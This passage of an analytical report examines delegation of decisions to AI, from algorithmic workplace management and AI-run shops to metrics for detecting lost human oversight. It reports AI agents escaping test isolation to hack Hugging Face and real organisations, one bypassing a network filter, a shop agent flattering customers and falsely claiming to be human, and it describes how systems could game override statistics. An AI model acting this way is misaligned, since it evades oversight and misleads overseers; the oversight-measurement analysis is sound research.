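That evidence is poor, however, because it comes from officials and companies promoting their systems, from anonymous officers who were troubled by what they had done, and from lawsuits that most governments would never face. A promise to keep people in control of nuclear weapons is almost impossible for outsiders to verify. An army could truthfully announce that a person had approved every strike whether its officers studied each target or approved it in 20 seconds.

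Human control over the final decision may also matter less if AI speeds up the steps before it. On the first day of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy and most of his advisers leaned towards bombing the missile sites. They argued in secret for almost a week, and he chose a naval blockade instead. An AI system could have given him a ranked list of options within an hour. He would still have made the decision himself, but he might have made it on the first day, while he still leaned towards bombing.

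## Firms managed by algorithms and firms run by AI agents

A company needs only a contract with a supplier and a manager willing to try it to put software in charge of its staff. It does not have to ask a parliament or tell the public, so many people already take daily instructions from software, even in countries whose ministries have automated very little. A few companies have gone further and let an AI agent run a whole business.

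### Software as a supervisor

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign work or to monitor, evaluate or discipline workers. Ride-hailing companies use it for nearly everything a supervisor would do. The app offers a driver a trip, shows the fare and gives them a few seconds to accept. Passengers rate the driver afterwards. If the average rating falls too low, or the software detects what looks like fraud, the driver can lose access to the app, which has the same effect as being fired.

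Warehouses use similar methods on employees. A scanner records each item a worker handles, and software compares the worker's pace with a target and counts the minutes between scans. In 2019 the news site The Verge reported that Amazon's system automatically generated warnings and dismissals for low productivity, and that one Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for this reason in just over a year. Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system.

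Courts have sometimes examined whether a firm's staff really review its automated decisions. In a 2023 case before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions to remove drivers from its app for alleged fraud. The court found this review little more than symbolic, so the drivers had the protection that European data law gives against fully automated decisions.

Three recent surveys indicate how common this is. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a survey of managers in 2025. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports on AIM-WORK, a survey of workers by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *A new world of work* gives first results from the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey, for which Eurofound, an EU agency, interviewed more than 36,000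 workers.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries | Their firm has at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers: 90% in the United States, 79% on average in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, 40% in Japan |
| AIM-WORK | Over 70,000 workers in all EU countries | Software sets their schedule (24%) or assigns their tasks (21%) |
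| Working Conditions Survey | Workers across Europe (EU figures given here) | A computer program monitors their performance (17%), allocates their tasks (16%) or determines when they work (10%) |

The managers' figures are much higher partly because a firm counts if it has even one tool, even if that tool affects only one team. The OECD's definition also includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock might qualify. The two worker surveys differ on schedules, probably because their questions are worded differently. A worker whose manager adjusts a computer-generated rota could reasonably say both that software sets her schedule and that it doesn't determine when she works.

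Employers seem to delegate the milder decisions first. In the four European countries, 69% of managers said their firms had tools to instruct workers, but only 35% said they had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% reported tools to sanction poor performance. The Joint Research Centre classed only 2% of EU workers as fully "platformised", meaning subject to all the main types of digital monitoring and algorithmic management.

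These tools don't necessarily weaken managers. About 60% of the managers who used them told the OECD that their decisions had improved, partly because they had more information and autonomy. In Aghion and Tirole's model, such a manager would be a better-informed delegator and so have more real authority. But 28% said it was unclear who was accountable when a decision was wrong, and 27% couldn't follow the software's logic. A manager who can't follow the logic of a recommendation may feel better informed but be unable to check whether the recommendation is right.

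According to Eurofound, a computer program decides some part of the work for 26% of workers. This group consists of the 15% of all workers who have such a program and know of a clear procedure for disputing its decisions, and the 11%, or about one worker in nine, who have one but know of no such procedure.

### Two laws against firing by machine

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers work that people get through apps, from food delivery to translation. If a platform directs and controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that automated monitoring and decision-making count as evidence of that control, whatever the contract calls the worker. A company that manages people closely through an app will therefore find it harder to deny that it employs them.

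The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm and requires platforms to explain how their systems monitor and evaluate people. Workers can ask a human to review significant decisions. Governments had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026, but Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) found in late November that only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't even published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries that miss the deadline, as it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for delays in implementing another directive.

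Even when every country has complied, a shop assistant whose employer schedules her shifts automatically will get none of these rights, because she doesn't work through a platform. The Joint Research Centre suggests extending the debate to people like her.

California's Senate Bill 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", applies to ordinary employers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, an employer may not rely "solely" on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the result, and the employer must tell the worker in writing that it used the system. The employer can't use a result that the reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading.

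The human reviewer can use either the data behind the result or other evidence, such as interviews. A reviewer who checks a low productivity score against the scans that produced it will probably confirm the score. She would have to talk to somebody to learn, for example, that the worker had stopped to help an injured colleague. The law allows this but doesn't seem to require it. The law also leaves "primarily" undefined, so employers have a reason to describe the software as one factor among several.

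Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes that the earlier bill would have covered contractors as well as employees, and nearly all employment decisions, including hiring, promotion and the assignment of work. Under the narrower law, software can still cut someone's shifts until she quits, unless a court decides that this counts as discipline. The law restricts the automation of firing and discipline but leaves employers free to automate daily management decisions, which they were already delegating first.

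### Claudius and the tungsten cubes

Most managers still supervise the software that helps them, but in 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, tried letting the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop without a human manager. The shop, in Anthropic's San Francisco office, had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. People at Andon Labs restocked the shop and, without telling Claudius, also acted as its wholesaler.

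Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused to sell anything dangerous. But it lost money, largely because it behaved as though it wanted to please everyone who wrote to it. It sold metal cubes at a loss and gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all its customers. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. For about a day it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer, and Anthropic never fully worked out why.

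According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models and better tools nearly eliminated the loss-making weeks in the second phase, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that required Claudius to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

Giving Claudius a boss worked less well. Anthropic made a second agent, Seymour Cash, chief executive to impose some discipline. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved roughly eight requests for leniency for each one it refused, and refunds tripled. Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius because both ran on the same model. Neither saw a problem with a contract to fix the price of onions in advance until an employee told them that an American law of 1958 forbids it. This is direct but small evidence against the hope that one AI system will catch another's mistakes.

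Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a lot of human help. It has an interest in showing that Claude can do useful work, which makes its long account of the failures easier to believe. But the customers were unusual in that many of them were trying to trick the shop, and a competent human shopkeeper might also have struggled with that.

### Luna and Mona

Andon Labs moved on to a real shop in April 2026. An agent called Luna, built on Claude models, received $100,000 and instructions to open a profitable store in San Francisco. It chose the goods, interviewed applicants by video with its camera off, and set the prices and shifts. Fortune (2026) quotes Andon's co-founder Lukas Petersson as saying the company's businesses have zero human "decision-makers", but Andon Labs legally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

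After five months Luna had just over $60,000 left, with revenue of about $20,000 and AI costs of about the same, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* instead says the shop was down $62,000 after four months, so one of the two articles may have confused the amount lost with the amount left. Both figures probably make Luna's results look better than they were. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month plus the AI bill would come to $57,500. If the account started at $100,000, took in $20,000 and still holds about $60,000, that leaves almost nothing for stock and three employees' wages, so Andon Labs is presumably paying some of the costs separately.

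Luna was a lenient manager. It approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and it let 27 late arrivals pass without a warning. It also posted an employee's salary where colleagues could read it. One employee told the New York Times, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation."

In August, several outlets reported that an AI had fired a human. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reported that the employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts and that Luna, the AI manager, had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. According to *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026), the lab prompted Luna to look for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried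 it out. With a written notice, the dismissal would probably satisfy California's new law, since anyone could check an attendance record.

Andon's café in Stockholm has done worse. Its agent, Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and spent about $38,000 while the café took in $9,000, according to the Israeli news site ynet. It ordered 120 eggs even though the café had no stove. Andon then switched Mona to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which cut back on orders. In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that the fee to run the model often matched or exceeded the day's takings.

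These trials are evidence that competition isn't yet forcing owners to replace managers with agents. In Critch's Production Web scenario, automated firms drive out the others, but a café owner who copied Mona would go bankrupt. Luna's revenue of about $4,000 a month wouldn't cover the rent even if the AI were free. Andon can keep both businesses open because it wants research results, a reason few other owners have.

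Two badly run shops are weak evidence about the next few years, however. Within months, Project Vend was profitable in most weeks, largely because of better models and simple tools. Petersson has also said that more ruthless models made more money in his company's tests. If that holds in real businesses, competition would reward owners for choosing agents that are harder on their staff, and treatment as kind as Luna's would be among the first things to disappear.

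### A company without people

Neither shop is legally independent. Andon Labs owns the company that runs the San Francisco store and can close it at any time. Company law generally requires human directors, which is meant to prevent such independence. Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, is stricter than Britain because it requires every director to be a natural person.

A few organisations have nevertheless announced an AI board member. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL, which was legally only an observer. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that a system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. As with Albania's Diella, the title is a poor guide to the system's power. One vote on a board of people rarely decides the outcome. VITAL may have had more influence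 than SKAI despite having no vote, because the human directors reportedly agreed not to make any investment it hadn't backed. That gave it a veto, which the directors could withdraw at any time.

The American law professor Shawn Bayern found a way that a company might operate with no people in it at all. He set it out in 2014 in "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC". An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American type of business whose owners are called members. Bayern's argument has four steps:

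1. A person founds an LLC and is its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement, the company's internal rules, which says that the company will do whatever a certain piece of software decides.
3. The founder gives the company some property.
4. The founder withdraws, and the agreement says that the company will continue without any members.

Although the software wouldn't be a legal person, the company would be, and it could own property, sign contracts and sue while following the software's decisions. American LLC laws usually dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time (90 days in one widely used model law), but Bayern argued that this is only a default rule, which the operating agreement can change. He also suggested that two companies could own each other, so that each would have a member without needing a human one.

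The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that legislators plainly never intended this and that courts would refuse to allow it. That seems likely if someone had been harmed and a judge had to decide who should pay. Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, was less confident, because states compete for registration fees and a company can choose the state with the weakest rules. No court seems to have ruled on the question.

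A memberless company would fill a gap in the Production Web story, because it would have no shareholders to pay. It could keep reinvesting its profits in its software's goal. Revoking its power would fall to the state, because the company would have no owners.

The third step is the difficult one, because someone has to give the property away. People sometimes give companies to bodies that nobody owns. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, for instance, has no owners and controls one of Europe's largest drug companies, but it has a human board and a public authority supervises it. A founder who wanted neither would also need a bank account, and banks normally ask for a named person who controls it. Mona had similar trouble in Stockholm, where most business dealings require an electronic identity tied to a national identity number. For now, these routine identity checks are probably a bigger barrier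 to a memberless company than LLC law.

### When AI companies delegate their own research

AI companies have a particular reason to automate their own work, since they sell the tools for doing it. In September 2026, Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, though people still supervised that work.

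Anthropic measured itself and used its own models as raters, so the index could change if the models rated the work differently, even if the work stayed the same. "Leading" research also doesn't mean choosing what to research. Even so, an increase from almost nothing to a quarter in six months would be far faster than anything in the histories of the shoguns or the East India Company.

The kind of work delegated matters as much as the amount. When a ministry delegates housing claims, people at the supplier can still change the system's aims. If Claude increasingly leads the research that produces the next Claude, the people at the supplier could end up in the ministry's position, approving changes they no longer fully understand. Wiener's objection that whoever can alter the machine is the real ruler would then be weaker. A rating of 26% under supervision doesn't show that this has happened.

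Events that same summer showed that the companies can still stop. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got around a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

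| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, as announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Cybersecurity tests by outside parties, and its riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments, as reported on 31 August |
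| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, announced by 25 September | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |

Accounts differ on what caused the last pause. The Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, traced it to the incident on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Neither company seems to have published what its pauses cost, but OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

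These pauses are the best evidence so far that delegation to very capable AI can be withdrawn in practice. Two companies in fierce competition stopped some of their most important work without a court order, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible to refuse. It probably helped that both had suffered embarrassing incidents within weeks of each other, so neither had to fear that its main rival would carry on as normal. A company acting alone might have found it harder to stop.

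But pausing AI agents is easier than having people take back the work. When OpenAI left its training undone for two weeks, the main result was delay, and nobody had to do the agents' work by hand. A ministry that suspended its housing system would need clerks who could take over immediately.

To stop its agents, a company also has to notice what they are doing. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI had the formal power to stop the agents, but it learned what they had done about a week after they had finished. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, one of the most expert AI companies in the world found out too late, though the events took much less time.

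### From managing staff to governing the public

Private management could turn into public rule if firms set the terms for whole markets, governments came to run on systems those firms supply, and a few AI models made the decisions in most of the firms. All three are happening to some extent.

A firm can set terms for a market without owning much of it. RealPage, an American company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. ProPublica reported in 2022 that landlords adopted as many as 90% of its suggestions, according to former employees. Tenants who disliked the rent in one building could find that the same software had priced the next one. RealPage had something like the power to set a price policy for a city until the government objected. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued, alleging that the software helped competing landlords align their rents by pooling private data. A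 settlement proposed in November 2025 would restrict the data it can use.

Suppliers can also influence what a state can do. In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend its Starlink internet service to Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and Elon Musk refused. Ukraine had no substitute, so a foreign businessman decided a military question. The Pentagon was in a stronger position when it fell out with Anthropic, because it could order its staff to use other companies' models. People made the decisions in both disputes, so these cases are evidence of rule by suppliers, not by AI.

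The third development, the use of a few models in many positions, is closer to the thesis because it could remove choice without anyone intending it. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 4 million job applications that one vendor's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The study found racial disparities and a "systemic rejection rate" of 10%, which presumably means the share of applicants who were rejected by every employer they applied to.

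Employers who share an algorithm are more likely to reject the same people. Suppose five employers each reject 60% of applicants. If they judge independently, about 8% of applicants will fail with all five, compared with 60% if they all use the same score and pass mark. Real employers fall somewhere between these extremes because weak applicants tend to do badly everywhere, so the 10% figure alone can't show how much harm the shared algorithm did.

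The usual reply is that customers, courts and owners can still discipline a firm. Customers can do so when the people harmed by a bad decision are also the people who pay, as Mona's customers did by buying their coffee somewhere else. But employers pay for screening software, and an applicant it wrongly rejects can't take her business elsewhere. The same is true of tenants and warehouse workers.

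Courts have done more for such people, as they did for the Uber drivers in Amsterdam. But a court can help only if the claimant knows that software made the decision and a law forbids what it did. The notices that California now requires will help workers find out that software made a decision, but only about discipline or dismissal. Putting a rule into law can take years even after it has been agreed, as the delays by EU governments show.

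Owners have the most direct control, and they used it in the pauses, but they don't always win. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its full legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The staff's threat defeated the board, but AI agents can't threaten to resign, so a board might find it easier to overrule a company run by agents if it could keep the business going without them. Owners also intervene mainly when something threatens the company, and screening that wrongly rejects the same people everywhere may still be profitable.

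The rejected applicant is the hardest case for this reply. She isn't the vendor's customer, she owns none of its shares, and she may never learn that it scored her. A regulator with access to the vendor's records could still act for her, but it would have to analyse them itself, because the vendor's audits had pooled the results and found no bias.

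## Signs by which AI rule could be detected

A regulator with access to a vendor's records would still have to know what to look for. Accumulated delegation involves no coup or founding statute, and the old titles stay in place, much as the Frankish mayors of the palace kept a king to receive ambassadors. Boudreaux told RAND that losing control to AI might not feel like a loss, because decisions would seem to get easier. Moon and Boudreaux add that there are no widely accepted metrics for tracking this loss of control.

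Annual reports can also hide a slow change. Suppose the share of cases decided by the housing ministry's system rises from zero by five percentage points a year. The ministry could truthfully report a small change every year, yet after 16 years the system would decide 80% of cases. Comparing each year with a fixed starting year would show the total change.

### What to measure

In the interview, Boudreaux suggested tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision AI handles. He and Moon also recommend tracking how many people belong to decisive coalitions, and whether organisations could restore human decision-making. The earlier questions about sovereignty suggest three more signs: who drafts the options, who prevails in a disagreement, and whether anyone could still do the work without AI.

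| Sign | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Share of recommendations that people reverse | It is low both for an excellent system and for an inattentive overseer |
| Time per decision | Time spent on each file, compared with the time needed to read it | A clerk can leave a file open without reading it |
| Breadth of authority | A list of every task the system drafts, advises on or decides | One entry can cover hundreds of tasks |
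| Human share of decisive coalitions | The smallest groups that can settle a decision, and how many members are people | A person who signs everything still counts |
| Who drafts the options | Options that an independent team finds and the system left out | The team can miss the same options |
| Who prevails in a disagreement | The clerk's own judgment, recorded before she sees the recommendation, compared with the final decision | The system may prevail because it is right |
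| Skill | Test cases that staff decide without AI | Skilled staff may be too few to run the office |
| Ability to restore human decisions | Backlog and errors when one office switches the system off | Other offices can lend it staff |

Some of these signs can already be measured in companies. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the AI agents employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Much of that output may not have needed reading, but employees can't have checked whatever they had no time to read. But according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input, so people still set the pace. If that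 figure fell sharply, it would be worth finding out what the agents had stopped asking people about.

Measuring breadth requires someone to add up the handovers, but in the four-step thesis no one is responsible for doing this. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* proposes that American federal agencies publish inventories of the AI they use in decisions, including the criteria it applies, its known limitations and how to appeal. An inventory should also record what the system does with each task. Otherwise, a ministry could replace a tool that drafts decisions with one that makes them, and the number of entries would stay the same.

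For high-stakes areas such as the military and critical infrastructure, Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider requiring a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions. A law might, for example, require two officials to agree before anyone loses their housing support. This would stop an AI system from acting alone, but it wouldn't help if both officials signed whatever the system recommended.

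Boudreaux writes down his own ideas before he consults a model, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him. A ministry could use the same habit to measure how much a system influences its clerks. Suppose clerks in two offices record their own view of 1,000 cases before they see the system's recommendations. In one office they disagree with the system 10 times and keep their view every time. In the other they disagree 150 times and give way in 140. Both offices override the system in 1% of cases, but it has far more influence in the second. The clerks there may have been right to give way, so an auditor would have to check whether their original views or the system's recommendations were correct in those 140 cases.

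Testing whether people could take over again is the most disruptive measurement, because it means switching something off. The results can also be too optimistic. Ten ministries might each pass the test by planning to rehire the same few hundred retired clerks, and the plans would fail if all ten needed them in the same month. Skill may not decline steadily. MIT has published a summary of a theoretical model in which very accurate AI agents discourage people from learning, which erodes shared knowledge and can create a tipping point. If ministries work like this, good test scores from today's clerks would give little warning of a sudden decline, so it would help to count the trainees who are learning to decide cases themselves.

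### What a 1% override rate means

The override rate combines how often the system is wrong with how often people notice:

override rate = (share of recommendations that are wrong × share of those that people reverse) + (share that are right × share of those that people reverse)

The table compares two offices that handle 100,000 recommendations each. To keep it simple, it assumes that clerks never reverse a correct one.

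| | Attentive office | Inattentive office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that clerks reverse | 1,000 (80%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Mistakes that reach claimants | 250 | 9,000 |
| Expected catches if auditors plant 200 errors | 160 | 20 |
| Expected mistakes in 1,000 approved cases that auditors recheck | 2 or 3 | 91 |

To plant errors, auditors replace some of the system's recommendations with wrong ones and don't tell the clerks which. If a clerk approves one, the auditors correct it before it affects a claimant. Dividing the override rate by the share of planted errors that clerks catch gives an estimate of how often the system is wrong. This is 1% ÷ 0.8, or 1.25%, in the attentive office and 1% ÷ 0.1, or 10%, in the inattentive one. With only 200 planted errors, the second estimate is rough and could by chance fall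 anywhere from about 7% to 15%, but that whole range is well above 1.25%.

Planting errors to test whether clerks are paying attention works only if the errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. Even an inattentive clerk would notice a claim from someone born in 1790. Independent review avoids this problem because reviewers look for real mistakes. They decide a random sample of approved cases from scratch, without seeing the system's recommendations. This review costs more, and it requires people who can still decide cases without the system.

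Independent review is harder to interpret when decisions involve discretion. If reviewers disagree with the system in 9% of cases, that may not indicate a problem, because two competent officials might disagree with each other just as often. Giving every sampled case to two reviewers would show how much disagreement is normal.

### A planted-error test of real overseers

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running code, used to ask users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they approved 97% of these requests, an override rate of 3%. To find out how carefully people read the requests, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The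 refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If ordinary users were equally inattentive and refused only dangerous commands, a 3% override rate would mean that about 22% of all commands were dangerous. That is hard to believe, so people must mostly have refused for other reasons, such as wanting the work done differently. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of both the agent's safety and its users' vigilance.

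Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval. The same people can look passive or demanding depending on which decisions someone counts. A ministry should probably measure how often officials override AI on important choices, such as the content of a regulation, and not average those overrides with thousands of routine letters.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. Anthropic also ran the study while deciding on a product change. In August 2026, it replaced human approval of each action with an automated check as the default on several plans. The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study, so the change may well have made users safer. The change also closely resembles the first step of the thesis, because evidence that people were checking badly became a good reason to stop asking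 them, and their approval rate can't be tracked once they are no longer asked.

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving actions to watching for trouble. They may also have been attempting harder tasks that needed more correction.

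The same study covered about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper limit, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where their judgment might matter more.

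Anthropic argues that governments shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The planted-error test supports that view, although Anthropic sells agents and would benefit if governments agreed. A government could instead require a ministry to show that its overseers catch a certain share of planted errors, and let the ministry choose how they do it.

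### What usage data can show

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for signs of lost control, meaning exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

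In a separate set of user-rated conversations, such risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Users also gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. If the same is true of ministers and clerks, satisfaction surveys would be useless for detecting the problem.

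These figures describe individuals, and Sharma and colleagues could see only one conversation at a time. Every clerk in a ministry could have sensible conversations with an AI system while the ministry lost the ability to work without it. The researchers' definition of disempowerment wouldn't necessarily include that loss, because it treats losing a skill as harmful only if people need the skill to understand the world or act on their values.

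Other data track how people divide work with AI. Anthropic distinguishes automation, in which someone hands over a whole task, from augmentation, in which the person and Claude work on it together. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Economic Index* reported that the share of conversations in which people delegated complete tasks had risen from 27% to 39%. Four months later Anthropic found that augmentation had grown again, to just over half of conversations on its website. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives the figure as 52%, down from 57% a year earlier. The shift toward automation over the full year was therefore slower than the September report alone suggested.

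These percentages can also miss increases in delegation that happen when people switch products. In June, Anthropic (2026) reported that a typical conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in its chat and Cowork products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Claude had more freedom to make decisions in Claude Code, and about two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated the same tasks more fully there. If many people moved from chat to Claude Code, delegation would rise even if the figures for chat didn't change.

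The US Census Bureau's survey of firms is independent of AI developers and covers the whole economy, but it is much less detailed. The share of firms that reported using AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. The survey counts a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements the same as a lender that lets an AI agent refuse loans, so it measures how many firms use AI but not how much authority they have given it.

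Most of the detailed evidence therefore comes from AI developers, and nearly all of the figures here come from one of them, Anthropic. Its researchers used Claude to classify most of the conversations, and privacy rules make it hard for outsiders to check the results. A developer also can't see what happens outside its software, so a clerk who appears to accept a draft immediately may have printed it and argued about it with a colleague for an hour.

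### When to raise the alarm

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues propose "Institutional Safety Levels", thresholds at which a public body would have to add safeguards. For example, a court that went from using AI only for internal research memos to using it to recommend bail or sentences would have to tell the people affected, keep full records and have a human sign off on each decision. Using AI to draft text with legal force would require an outside audit or advance permission. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want the public to help set these thresholds.

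A threshold like this is easy to apply because a new use of AI is visible. It helps less with uses already approved. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a minister with too many systems to supervise checks each one less, even if none of them gains a new task. To detect that, the minister would also need thresholds for measured oversight, such as the share of planted errors that clerks catch. Nobody has the data to say what that share should be, and it would depend on the stakes, since a mistake about a prison sentence matters much more than one about a parking permit.

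Alarms will sometimes be false. If each of the eight signs had an independent 10% chance of a false alarm in any year, an office with nothing wrong would still set off at least one alarm in about 57% of years. For most alarms, a closer inspection, such as a planted-error test, would make more sense than a shutdown. Failing a test of whether people could take over again is more urgent, because a ministry that can't work without the system can't do much about any other alarm.

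### How people could game the signs

Any of these numbers could become less informative once somebody's job depends on it. Clerks who had to reverse at least 5% of recommendations could change trivial details until they reached 5%. A supplier could have its system make an occasional obvious mistake so that clerks had something to correct. A ministry that knew the date of a shutdown test could hire temporary staff for the week.

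An override can also have no lasting effect. The Machines in Asimov's story adjusted their later advice to cancel out an executive's disobedience, so his override would have looked normal in the statistics. Auditors could check whether an override was still in force a year later, and whether the system had compensated for it elsewhere.

Auditors should keep their own logs if they can, because a system that records its own overrides could leave some out. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want public bodies to keep standard records of the inputs, model version and sources behind each decision, so that auditors can compare cases. They also want officials to be able to change one input and see whether the decision changes. This test is better evidence than the system's own explanation, which may not match how it reached the decision.

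### If the government doesn't want anyone to know

A national audit office could collect most of this data if it had a legal right to the logs and permission to plant errors. Granting these powers while ministers still expected good results would help, because a government that wanted to hide its dependence on AI could later refuse access, or cite security or a supplier's trade secrets.

Outsiders would then have to rely on information that gets out of the institution. Applicants could pool their decision letters and compare the wording and the times. If 5,000 people received individual refusals within the same minute, probably no one had just read their files. But a ministry could easily defeat this test by delaying the letters. Any staff who still handled the cases could also talk to journalists, as the Israeli officers did about Lavender.

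Journalists have sometimes learned much more when officials cooperated. In 2023 Lighthouse Reports and Wired published an analysis of the algorithm that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for fraud investigations. They could examine how it worked because the city had disclosed it, while other governments had refused similar requests.

A foreign AI company might know more about a ministry's use of AI than the country's parliament does, because it could see how many requests the ministry sent each day. The company's home government could demand those figures. But Anthropic says it can't reliably link separate requests from a customer's agent into a single piece of work, or see whether a person reviews the result afterwards. If a government ran an openly available model on its own computers, no supplier would see even the number of requests.

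Outsiders can sometimes show that nobody could have reviewed a decision. Showing that human review works is much harder, because it usually requires planting errors or rechecking files, which the government would have to allow.
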